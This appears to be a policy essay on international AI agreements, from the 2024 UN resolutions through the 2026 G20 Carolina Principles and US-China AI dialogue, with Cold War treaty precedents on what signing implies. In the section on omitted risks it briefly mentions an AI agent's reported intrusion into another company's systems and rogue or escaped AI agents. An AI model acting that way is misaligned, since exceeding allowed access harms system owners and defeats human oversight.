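In March and July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI, both by consensus. The United States led the first, UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). China was not among the 55 sponsors named in the draft of 11 March. When the Assembly adopted the resolution ten days later, China was one of 123 countries co-sponsoring it with the United States, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). China led the second, UN General Assembly's *Enhancing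 international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors. In *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (2024), Zhang describes the United States as a "last-minute addition" to the co-sponsors.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced the one text that the United States declined to sign. The list of signatories that Canada published with the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) has 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher, such as the 63 signatories in Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*, which also notes the American and British absence.

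A year later in New Delhi, all three governments signed. The final list of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 90 countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and Cuba, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports counted 86 countries and two organizations.

The last text came out of a G20 ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the principles could be applied "within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, and The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that these included China and Russia. Readers can't confirm this from the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging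 Technologies* (2026), which lists no names and is issued only on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". The G20 has 21 members, counting the European and African Unions, and President Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the leaders' summit in Florida in December 2026. The claim that all members agreed may therefore cover only those who attended the meeting.

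| Text | Contested wording | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, 2023 | Mentions human rights three times; allows for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | Joined | Joined |
| UN General Assembly, March 2024 | Human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted"; accepts "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches" | Led | Co-sponsored |
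| UN General Assembly, July 2024 | Human rights "must be respected"; calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" | Co-sponsored | Led |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | AI should be "human rights based"; gender equality; the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | Declined | Signed |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | No mention of human rights; "respecting national sovereignty" | Signed | Signed |
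| G20, Chapel Hill, 2026 | "Fundamental freedoms" and "national sovereignty", but not human rights or democracy | Led | Agreed |

None of the six is legally binding.

### Did rights language keep anyone out?

China joined all six texts, including the four that mention human rights. The American resolution of March 2024 even calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The United States could say that this covered software for tracking dissidents, while China could answer that none of its systems was *impossible* to operate lawfully.

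According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been trying to secure China's support since December, and the United States accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. Axios does not report what China asked for. The acceptance of "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches" may have helped, because it puts a strong statement about rights next to an assurance that each state will implement the resolution in its own way.

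The Chinese resolution then took over American wording. Its preamble lists qualities that AI should have, copying the March text from "human-centric" through full respect for human rights and international law. It omits "privacy preserving", which came next in the American list, and the call to stop using unlawful systems. Beijing was evidently willing to repeat a general commitment to human rights but less interested in repeating provisions that might apply to particular cases.

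In 2019, the G20 attached a set of AI principles to a ministerial statement, with China's agreement. Under those principles, the people who build and run AI systems should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The Chinese government says that it protects human rights, with economic development first among them, and that China is a democracy of its own kind. In a non-binding text, the words therefore work much like constructive ambiguity, because rival governments can each sign them while believing that the other falls short.

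So values language is less of an obstacle than advocates of omitting it suggest, at least where it creates no specific duty. Phrases that sort governments into groups are harder to agree on. Beijing would be asked to say which group it belongs to if a text appealed to states "sharing the same values", as the Council of Europe's convention does.

### Why Washington and London declined Paris

The American record changed with the administration. Under Biden, the United States joined three texts that mentioned "human rights". Trump took office in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration has since declined the one text that mentioned human rights and signed the two that did not.

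An objection to rights language could explain that pattern, but the US administration also disliked many other features of the Paris statement. The statement endorsed a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, warned against market concentration, and put AI's energy use on the agenda. Vice President J. D. Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. The statement also promised progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on matters such as poverty and climate. The following month, an American diplomat told the General Assembly that the United States rejected those goals. Neither the New Delhi declaration nor the Carolina Principles mentions the goals, gender equality or the UN panel. The texts differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from the signatures which difference mattered most.

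The British case is easier to interpret. Britain's Labour government had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has human rights in its title, five months before it declined the Paris statement, so it is unlikely to have objected to the phrase "human rights based". It said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security, which suggests it wanted more about risk.

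The host also affects what goes into a text. India opened the New Delhi declaration with a Sanskrit maxim about welfare and happiness for all, and later quoted another, "the world is one family". The United States signed the declaration, though it would resist the phrase "shared future for mankind" in a Chinese draft, which is close in meaning to the second maxim. Americans associate the Chinese phrase with Xi Jinping and Beijing's plans for the international order, while few associate the Indian maxim with anything they need to oppose. A drafter checking for values language should therefore consider who uses a phrase and for what purpose, as well as what it means.

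Hosts also want their meetings to succeed. Lutnick complained at Chapel Hill that "people sometimes like to stay out of consensus to make a point", and said that the ministers had kept to the topics on the table. A government may refuse to sign to send the host a message, even if it has no objection to the text.

The six texts are also weak evidence because they all reached the signing stage. The table would not include a draft that failed because China rejected its language on democracy, or one that its sponsors never showed to China because they expected China to reject that language. The texts do show that negotiators can leave human rights out of an AI text and get American, Chinese, European, Russian and Iranian agreement, as they did in New Delhi, which is all premise 2 requires. They do not show that negotiators had to leave human rights out, and China's signatures on the earlier texts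 suggest that they did not.

### What else disappeared

The later texts also leave out most of the earlier content on the dangers of AI. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentions deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control". The Paris statement commends the safety work of earlier summits but adds little about these risks. In New Delhi, 90 countries agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognized "industry-led voluntary measures". The Carolina Principles have one clause on maintaining "appropriate risk management" in regulatory trials and some general phrases about weighing risks against opportunities.

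The ministers in Chapel Hill had new reasons to say more. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent's recent intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg that attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely, but the text does not include this concern.

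The omission of values language is not to blame for this. The Bletchley text included both human rights and catastrophic risk, and the hosts of the later meetings cared more about investment and access to AI. But the comparison shows that the number of signatories is a poor measure of success, because drafters who remove everything that anyone objects to can also remove the subject that made the agreement worth having. None of the six texts contains a duty as specific as "notify the other side within 24 hours", so they can't show whether leaving out values language can protect such a duty.

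### Is silence on rights a concession?

A critic can still object to leaving rights out. Earlier AI texts mentioned them, so readers will notice when a later one does not. Diplomats like to reuse wording from the most recent text that everyone accepted, and a government that wants to keep rights out of the next text can cite the New Delhi declaration as precedent. The omission was also one-sided, because the declaration dropped rights, which critics invoke against governments, but kept "national sovereignty", which is also values language and is the phrase governments most often use to deflect criticism of their conduct at home.

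I find the part about one-sidedness convincing, because a text that leaves out "human rights" but affirms sovereignty still uses one side's values language. Drafters who want to be even-handed should omit both or include both. The Carolina Principles come closer to this by including both "fundamental freedoms" and "national sovereignty", although they too omit "human rights" from the UN's usual phrase, "human rights and fundamental freedoms". They also refer to "members' commitments to fundamental freedoms", so a member can say it is only upholding whatever it has already promised.

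The claim that China won a concession is weaker. China had already signed four texts with rights language, so it had no obvious need to get the phrase out of the fifth. The phrase was also already missing from a revised draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which is almost identical to the final declaration, so the omission was not a last-minute deal at the summit. It may instead have been a concession to Washington, or the Indian hosts may have preferred to write about development.

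How much a government concedes by leaving values language out depends on what the agreement is about. The New Delhi declaration covers AI in education, work and public life, so a reader would expect it to mention the rights of the people affected. The same reader would not look for a paragraph on free speech in an agreement about warning another government that an AI agent has escaped into its power grid. Such an agreement does not repeal any earlier text, and each government can go on citing the 2024 resolutions and its human rights treaties.

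Drafters who are still worried about the omission can cite an earlier text without repeating its words. China's resolution reaffirmed the American one by number, and the G20 (2026), in a companion text on AI skills, acknowledged its own earlier AI principles, which refer to democratic values. Drafters can also add a without-prejudice clause saying that the agreement does not affect any party's human rights obligations. Beijing might resist that clause in a bilateral text, but it would be accepting less than it accepted at the UN.

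### Neutral between systems, but not between policies

The Carolina Principles raise a different worry, because they are neutral between members' systems but clearly favor one approach to regulation. They allow for each member's "respective legal frameworks and unique national circumstances", and *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026) reports that Kratsios told the ministers that adopting them would not mean harmonizing legal systems or standardizing regulators. Yet under the principles, governments should apply their existing rules for each sector to new technologies, "where appropriate", and confine new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law can't deal with. Governments should also consider what would be lost by delaying a technology when they evaluate a regulation.

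This is the Trump administration's policy, and it suits American companies. According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, the American goals largely match those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American and want less regulation. Canada's delegation had planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Critics can fairly say that the wording presents one side's programme as common sense.

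Defenders can reply that the programme is voluntary and that its undertakings begin with "We aim to". The EU agreed to it while keeping the AI Act, a large law written specifically for AI. China also agreed, and has kept its registration system and security assessments. According to Domino Theory, China's rules also call for algorithms to promote Core Socialist Values. Brussels and Beijing can both maintain that AI raises "novel considerations". Even Kratsios accepts that some technologies need new rules, and gave commercial drone deliveries as an example.

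The text is also milder than some accounts of it. According to Geo News, a White House official said before the meeting that the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The Star reports that the principles contain such a request, but the published text does not. Either the negotiators dropped the idea or it was only ever an American talking point.

However, if the same clause permits American voluntary testing, European legislation and Chinese content control, it does not restrain any of them. Everyone can accept the wording partly because it requires so little. A duty to report AI incidents would need tighter wording to be useful.

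A government can also use neutral wording against another government that accepted it. The Chinese resolution of July 2024, which the United States co-sponsored, calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The phrase names no country and would suit almost any economic system. On the day the resolution was adopted, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that American limits on investment in Chinese technology did not foster such an environment and called on Washington to lift them, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

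Washington did something similar two years later. The ministerial statement that accompanied the Carolina Principles, which the G20 adopted at the same meeting, promises to address "technology transfer requirements not on a voluntary basis" and "unnecessary data localization mandates". These are long-standing American complaints about China, though the statement doesn't name it. The statement also affirms that consumers will choose between AI models "through free market competition". It is odd that Beijing accepted this, since it decides which models Chinese consumers may use. China can call its own data rules necessary, but the sentence about free markets has no similar qualifier.

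Beijing described the meeting differently to its own public. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese report on the trade side of the talks, quotes a deputy commerce minister on open-source AI, on multilateralism, and on the UN as the main channel for setting standards. The report mentions the joint statement but not the Carolina Principles. The joint statement does not mention the UN.

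Neither episode shows that system-neutral wording is a trick. Any agreement that has an effect will favour some policy. A duty to report AI incidents, for example, favours openness over secrecy, which is acceptable when both governments want it. The risk is a clause that looks equal but requires much more of one side because of how it governs. The clause "each side shall test advanced models before release through its competent authorities" mentions no ideology and applies the same words to both countries. China might have to change very little because it already requires security assessments, but the United States could need a new law because its government's testing of models is voluntary. To find such problems, drafters have to ask what each government would have to do differently after signing.

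## When signing counts as endorsing the other side's model

A government may be satisfied that a text demands nothing unusual of it and still worry about what its signature will imply. Premise 3, that signing does not endorse the other side's governance model, has to hold in three senses, and each needs its own test. (Whether a government that signs shares the blame for the other's abuses is a separate, moral question.)

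- *Legal endorsement* occurs when a signature recognizes a government, a state or a claim, or commits the signatory to the other side's model. The test is whether the other side's lawyers could rely on the signature in a dispute the next day.
- *Political endorsement* occurs when an audience takes the signature as approval. The test is to pick the audience and find out what it concludes. People may have misread the text or never opened it, but their reaction still counts.
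- *Citation endorsement* occurs when a text supplies words that the other side can later quote as an accepted norm. The test is to take a sentence out of the document and put "both sides agreed that" in front of it. If the result is accurate and helps the rival's case, the signatory has a problem.

### Recognition and the test ban's three depositaries

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it and wanted as many other countries as possible to join. But the Soviet Union recognized East Germany, which the other two did not, and the United States recognized Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan, which the Soviet Union did not.

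The negotiators had to choose a depositary, the government or other body that keeps a treaty's original and receives other countries' ratifications. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had offered the Soviet Union, which would then have decided alone whether to accept ratifications from East Germany and Taiwan. According to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, suggested the UN, a neutral country or all three founders instead. The negotiators chose all three founders, and a country could join through whichever of them recognized it.

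For East Germany, the arrangement worked like this:

1. East Germany signed in Moscow on 8 August and ratified on 30 December, the dates given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.
2. The Soviet Union sent Britain a list of signatories that included East Germany. Britain replied that it could not accept the notification because it did not recognize East Germany as a sovereign state, as The Press' *Test-Ban Signing* (1963) reported.
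3. The United States left East Germany off its own list of parties, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, which covers only what other countries signed or deposited in Washington.
4. The ban still bound East Germany, through its undertaking to Moscow.

The right to refuse a regime's ratification rested on an oral understanding. Harriman's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* describes how he and Gromyko exchanged letters on the subject but withdrew them, because Gromyko's rejected Chiang's government so bluntly that Harriman feared it would hurt the treaty's chances in the Senate. Gromyko explained that Moscow accepted that Franco's government in Spain existed, despite having no diplomatic relations with it, but did not accept that Chiang's did. He then offered an understanding, "but not in writing", that Moscow would refuse Chiang's ratification but would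 not protest publicly if Washington accepted it. Harriman claimed the same right of refusal for the United States, and added that he wanted East Germany in the treaty "without prejudice" to the question of recognition. Ambassador Kohler's *Telegram 347 from Moscow, July 26* records that Washington cleared the understanding by telephone that afternoon, which allowed the delegations to initial the treaty.

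Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, called the treaty "the whole agreement" and said his negotiators had not made it conditional on any other understanding. That is hard to reconcile with Harriman's telephone call, although Kennedy had told reporters a week earlier that the two sides had discussed recognition in Moscow, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Kennedy Sees Chinese Threat*.

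The message also assured senators that joining the treaty could not "even imply recognition" of any regime. The *Draft Statement for Senator Humphrey*, written for one of the treaty's supporters, explains that recognition legally depends on intent, so a government does not recognize another by joining the same multilateral treaty unless it means to. The United States and East Germany had both subscribed to the 1949 Geneva Conventions on war victims, and the two Germanies had both joined an agreement against obscene publications.

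Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, remained worried about Article IV, which allowed each party to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". On the day of the signing, he told the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that once East Germany joined, those words would expressly recognize its sovereignty and set a precedent. He thought Washington had made this concession "much too cheaply", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*. The stock phrase would have troubled nobody in a treaty among recognized states, but it became contentious because East Germany was going to sign.

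NZPA-Reuter's *W. Germany Signs Pact* reported that West Germany nevertheless signed two weeks later, with a declaration that it still did not recognize East Germany. The American list records similar statements by seven other governments, among them South Korea and the Philippines. Egypt declared that its ratification implied no recognition of Israel, and withdrew the statement in 1980, after the two countries had made peace. A cable from Rangoon released by the CIA predicted that Burma would reject an East German notice of adherence, or at least not answer it. The United States did not open relations with East Germany until 1974, after West Germany had reached an agreement with it.

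Premise 3 therefore holds in the legal sense, as long as the signatories make their intentions clear. It should be even easier to satisfy in an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, which have recognized each other since 1979. Taiwan is the main exception. If each side had to report AI incidents "in its territory", someone would ask whether China's duty covered Taiwan, so the drafters would need a without-prejudice clause.

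The 1963 technique would work less well for a multilateral treaty on AI incidents. East Germany could comply with the test ban by not testing, without contacting Washington, and under the Humphrey draft, the Soviet government was to handle any contacts. The text in Kennedy's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) required a party to give the others three months' notice before withdrawing, so sending the notice through Moscow would hardly have mattered. A warning about a runaway AI agent might have to arrive within hours, and passing it through a third government would take some of that time.

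### What audiences made of Helsinki

The leaders of 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union got a promise to respect Europe's existing frontiers, which it had wanted for twenty years. Western governments got commitments on human rights and on contacts between people across the Iron Curtain, and a statement that borders could change peacefully.

Many Americans saw the Helsinki Final Act as a surrender. In *Jerry, Don't Go*, a history of the opposition, Snyder counts 558 letters against the act and 32 for it in a sample of White House mail. Ronald Reagan, who would soon challenge President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination, said Ford's trip to sign the act put an American "stamp of approval" on the enslavement of Eastern Europe. The Wall Street Journal told Ford to stay home, calling the conference "purely symbolic" and a symbol of Soviet hegemony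 (quoted in *Helsinki and Human Rights*, American Diplomacy, 2014).

Many critics wrongly believed that the text formally recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Moscow had already secured most of what it wanted on frontiers through earlier treaties with West Germany. On 25 July Ford told a group of ethnic leaders and members of Congress that the United States had never recognized the annexation and was not doing so at Helsinki, which calmed them for a while. The next day he left a sentence saying this out of his departure speech because Kissinger thought it would insult the Soviets. Reporters already had the full version, so their coverage focused on the omission. Senator Henry Jackson concluded that either Brezhnev had intimidated Ford or Kissinger had talked him out of saying it.

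The issue came up again in a televised debate during the 1976 election, when a journalist suggested that the United States had virtually accepted Russian dominance of Eastern Europe at Helsinki. Ford replied that there was no Soviet domination there, and this answer hurt him more than the question had. Snyder thinks the controversy contributed to his defeat.

Meanwhile, people in the Soviet bloc began to use the human rights clauses. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to monitor Soviet compliance, and Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia also appealed to the act. Robert Gates, who served on Ford's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, credited the conference with sparking widespread resistance to communist rule. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* describes a legacy that neither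 critics nor supporters expected. But the clauses did not protect the people who quoted them. The Soviet authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp and had broken up the Moscow group by 1982. Communist rule in Eastern Europe lasted until 1989, and its end also owed much to economic failure and to Gorbachev's decision not to use force.

Premise 3 therefore fails as a general claim in the political sense. The human rights clauses succeeded too late to help Ford in 1976, when voters judged what they could see at the time. Snyder puts much of the blame on the White House's clumsy public relations, including its refusal to receive the exiled writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, so a better-prepared government might have suffered less. But no redrafting could have satisfied some critics, such as George Ball, a former under secretary of state, who complained about drinking "toasts to the division of Europe".

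### "Peaceful coexistence" in the Basic Principles

The dissidents were exploiting a citation endorsement by quoting words that Moscow had agreed to and thought harmless. Three years earlier, Washington had given Moscow a similar opportunity.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow in May 1972. The Soviet side had asked for common principles like those Washington had just accepted with China in the Shanghai Communiqué. It also wrote the draft, which the Americans accepted without significant changes, according to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*. In the version circulated by the United Nations, the first principle is that in the nuclear age "there is no alternative" to relations based on peaceful coexistence. The document fails the citation test because it was a joint statement, so Moscow could truthfully write that both sides had agreed to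 it.

Americans could read "peaceful coexistence" as meaning that the two countries would live in peace and leave each other alone. In Soviet doctrine, it was a form of class struggle in which states with different social systems avoided war with each other while the struggle between those systems continued by other means. A government could therefore practise it and still arm revolutionaries in Africa. Arbatov, the head of the Soviet institute for American studies, wrote in the Communist Party's theoretical journal that the events of 1972 were clashes between tendencies with class interests behind them, and that the main trend was towards stronger peaceful coexistence (*Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, 1973).

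American officials relied on a different sentence, in which both sides recognized that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with their aims. They took this as a promise of restraint around the world. When Moscow backed new allies in Angola and Ethiopia, they thought it had broken that promise. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente* describes President Jimmy Carter's speech at Annapolis in June 1978 as a signal of displeasure with the Soviet interpretation. Soviet officials had a comparable grievance, since Kissinger had worked successfully to push them out of Egypt.

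The principles also appeared in later texts. A later US-Soviet statement in the Ford Library's files praises progress on the basis of "peaceful coexistence and equal security" as set forth in 1972. The 1972 document refers to recognizing each side's security interests "based on the principle of equality", but it does not contain the words "equal security". Soviet arms negotiators used that phrase to argue that they deserved compensation for British and French nuclear weapons. A later text can thus change the wording it attributes to an earlier one, and if the other government signs it, the new wording becomes joint text too.

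How much this harmed the United States is debatable. Quoting "peaceful coexistence" did not win Moscow any territory or weapons, and Washington could quote its own sentence back. It probably did more damage to détente, the policy of relaxing tensions, because each government came to believe the other had cheated. The words "strategic stability" in the US-Chinese texts of 2026 may carry a similar risk.

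### Chinese phrases in UN resolutions

Beijing's equivalent is Xi Jinping's "community of shared future". Chinese diplomats have been putting the phrase into UN texts since about 2017, and other governments have reacted in different ways:

- In March 2017 the Security Council used the phrase in a resolution on Afghanistan. All fifteen members voted for it, including the United States.
- In March 2018 the Human Rights Council adopted a Chinese resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" that contained the phrase, by 28 votes to 1 with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. Its delegate said that China wanted to glorify its head of state by inserting his thoughts into the language of human rights, and that the talk of cooperation would benefit autocratic states at their people's expense.
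- In June 2020 the Council adopted a successor to that resolution by 23 votes to 16, with 8 abstentions. The United States had left the Council by then, so the opposition had spread well beyond Washington.
- In November 2022 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed three resolutions with the phrase, two on weapons in outer space and one on information security. Zhang (2022), in *Envoy stresses China's concept of shared future for humanity*, reports that a senior Chinese diplomat called attempts to block it "political manipulation".

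These votes are an imperfect guide to what governments think of the phrase, because governments were voting on whole resolutions. For instance, Western governments had other reasons to oppose the resolution against being the first to place weapons in space, including that it did not define a space weapon.

There is better evidence that Beijing values the phrase as a citation. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly First Committee includes "community of shared future for humankind"* (2022), a report by China's state news agency, notes that this was the sixth consecutive time the committee's resolutions had included it. Keeping count suggests that Beijing expects the repetition to matter. Critics predict that repetition will turn the phrase into an accepted norm, and that Beijing will then decide what the norm requires. The phrase is gaining acceptance in at least some UN bodies, but Beijing's control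 over its meaning is so far mostly a prediction, since it is hard to name a duty that any state has acquired because of the phrase. Still, a warning system for AI incidents would work equally well without it, so American negotiators have little reason to accept it in a joint paragraph.

A government that objects only to particular words in a resolution can vote for the text and dissociate itself from those words in an explanation of vote. The United States' *Explanation of vote* from the General Assembly's 2025 session dissociates the country from language on the Sustainable Development Goals, gender and the Pact for the Future in at least sixteen draft resolutions. American diplomats can cite it when someone quotes those words at them. However, the explanation is in a separate document, which a reader of the resolution may never see.

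Whether premise 3 holds in the citation sense therefore depends on how the joint part is drafted. It holds if each government would be content to hear every word of that part quoted back to it with the other's interpretation. It failed for the Basic Principles, and for the Soviet Union at Helsinki.

### What each device protects against

| Device | Legal sense | Political sense | Citation sense |
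|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | Little effect | Some help, because the audience can see the disagreement | Protect against words attributed to the other side, but not against joint ones |
| Constructive ambiguity | Can avoid a clear concession, as "acknowledges" did on Taiwan | Little help, since the rival will publicize its own reading | Makes matters worse |
| Interest-based preamble | Little effect | Some help, because it gives a reason for signing other than approval | Protects if it describes the danger in plain words |
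| Leaving out values language | Little effect | Mixed, because critics may attack the silence | The best protection |
| Without-prejudice clause | The best protection | Little help, since few people will read it | Helps only with the dispute it names |

None of the devices reliably prevents political endorsement. They all work through the text, and an audience may react to the handshake.

### Prestige, and the price of refusing

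Adenauer made this case against the test ban, and his objection didn't depend on what the treaty contained. He told McNamara that the ceremony in Moscow was a political victory for Khrushchev that would greatly increase his prestige without the Soviets giving anything up. He said it would reassure the doubters in Khrushchev's entourage and would not impress Eastern European governments that had begun to distance themselves from Moscow. Khrushchev did make use of the occasion. As governments lined up to sign, he called the treaty "a referendum on all continents", according to Time's *The Nonsigners*.

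Kissinger saw the same problem before Helsinki. He warned Ford that the solemn occasion and the simple message that peace had arrived would both favour the Soviet Union, while the West would have to explain that the achievements were modest and had yet to be proven. A rival gains prestige on the day of the signing, but the other side has to wait months or years to find out whether the rival will keep its promises.

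An AI agreement would raise the same difficulty. A photograph of the American and Chinese presidents signing it would suggest that Beijing is one of the two governments responsible for the world's safety from AI. Chinese officials could show it to audiences at home and in developing countries as evidence that their way of governing AI works. A preamble about shared dangers might strengthen that impression by presenting China as a responsible partner. Beijing has reason to worry too, since the same photograph would lend legitimacy to an American system that it accuses of hegemony.

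The objection is valid, but refusing to sign also harms a government. If Ford had stayed away from Helsinki, he would have divided the Western alliance, because so many European leaders were going. Refusal can also give the rival a propaganda victory. In 1963, as Time observed, attention turned to the countries that had not signed the test ban, above all China, which had to explain why it opposed a treaty that most of the world wanted. McNamara argued that the treaty was forcing communist parties everywhere to choose between Moscow and Beijing. Adenauer did not accept this, but the Sino-Soviet split deepened.

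A government that stays away also loses influence over the wording. In a statement reproduced by Human Rights Voices, the United States said it would not spend resources negotiating certain resolutions at the 2025 General Assembly and would vote against them instead. This avoids endorsing the resolutions, but other governments then write texts that they will go on quoting. Refusing to sign an AI agreement would also mean going without the warnings.

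So in the political sense, premise 3 must be replaced with the weaker claim that the approval an audience reads into the signature does less harm than going without the agreement. This is true of only some agreements. An exchange of general principles, without warnings or shared testing practice, would bring little benefit to offset the rival's gain in prestige.

Governments can also reduce the prestige of a signing by changing where it is held and who attends. Much of Adenauer's complaint was about the venue, and he asked McNamara twice why the signing had not taken place in Washington. That same summer, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the "hot line", a direct link between their capitals for use in a crisis. Their delegates to the disarmament talks signed the hot line memorandum in Geneva, and neither leader attended.

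## What Washington and Beijing have each published about their AI understandings

The United States and China have each published their own account of their understandings about AI, rather than signing a shared memorandum as the United States and the Soviet Union did for the 1963 hot line. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two countries' presidents discussed it in Lima that November and then three times in 2026. The table gives the main wording from each side.

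| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussed AI risk and safety; raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to US restrictions on Chinese AI; wants the UN as the main channel |
| Lima, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Makes the same point |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Fact sheet does not mention AI | The presidents agreed on a dialogue between the two governments |
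| Washington, September 2026 | "SI Dialogue"; channel for "SI incidents"; next exchange "by November 2026"; agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | "AI Dialogue"; channel for "AI incidents"; next exchange "in November 2026"; nothing on the term |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control; nothing on military decisions |

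### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. Each government publicized its own complaint without needing the other's permission. Beijing would have had to agree to publish the accusation of misuse in a joint text, and would probably have bargained over its tone, as Zhou and Kissinger did over the tone of their statements.

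The two presidents were more specific in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese summary included the same point. Neither government defined "human control" or proposed a way to check it. But the statement is clear about which decision it covers, unlike most of the later wording.

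Biden left office two months later without a second round of the Geneva talks, and the channel lapsed with the change of administration. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but did not present it as a revival. That September, the state broadcaster CCTV reported in a headline that, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, the two sides had held their "first" dialogue on AI. This wording suggests that little of the Geneva channel survived, though the ministry may have meant only the first dialogue with this administration.

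### Beijing, May 2026: what each side left out

The White House titled its fact sheet on the Beijing summit "Delivering for American Workers, Farmers, and Industry" and filled it with trade deals, such as an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed access to the Chinese market for American beef. It called two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. It did not mention AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed on an AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had also spoken publicly about AI after the summit, so Washington was not hiding the subject. Its officials may have thought that an AI dialogue would not appeal to the fact sheet's intended audience.

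*Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, identifies other differences between the two accounts. The White House reported Chinese commitments on rare earths and a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, neither of which appears in the Chinese readouts. Beijing reported that the leaders had discussed Taiwan and Ukraine, but the White House fact sheet left out both topics.

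Only Beijing had written down the AI dialogue at first, but in September it appeared in both governments' accounts of the Washington summit. On rare earths, the White House had announced in May that China "will address" American concerns about shortages, but in September it was still working on those concerns "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels". A readout alone therefore doesn't show whether a claim that only one government publishes is accurate or closer to a hope.

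The White House's most consequential omission is Taiwan. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Xi called it the "most important issue" in the relationship and warned of "clashes and even conflicts" if the two countries mishandled it. Leaving Taiwan out let the White House present the summit as being about trade. It also meant that readers had no American version to compare with Beijing's account of the Taiwan discussion.

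### "Strategic stability" and the word "respect"

In May, both governments published the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to The Asia Group, Xi introduced it and the White House adopted it. Liu describes the result as "a mutually useful ambiguity". In Washington, "strategic stability" usually means reducing the risk of war between rivals. Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave it a much wider meaning that included keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting China's core interests and path of development, and basing the relationship on the three joint communiqués.

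This resembles the trouble over "peaceful coexistence" in 1972, except that Nixon signed a joint document, so American officials could at least say the phrase was a compromise. In 2026 the White House wrote Xi's phrase into a text it alone controlled. Beijing can cite that American document for the phrase and add its own definition. Governments can evidently give each other quotable wording without negotiating a joint text.

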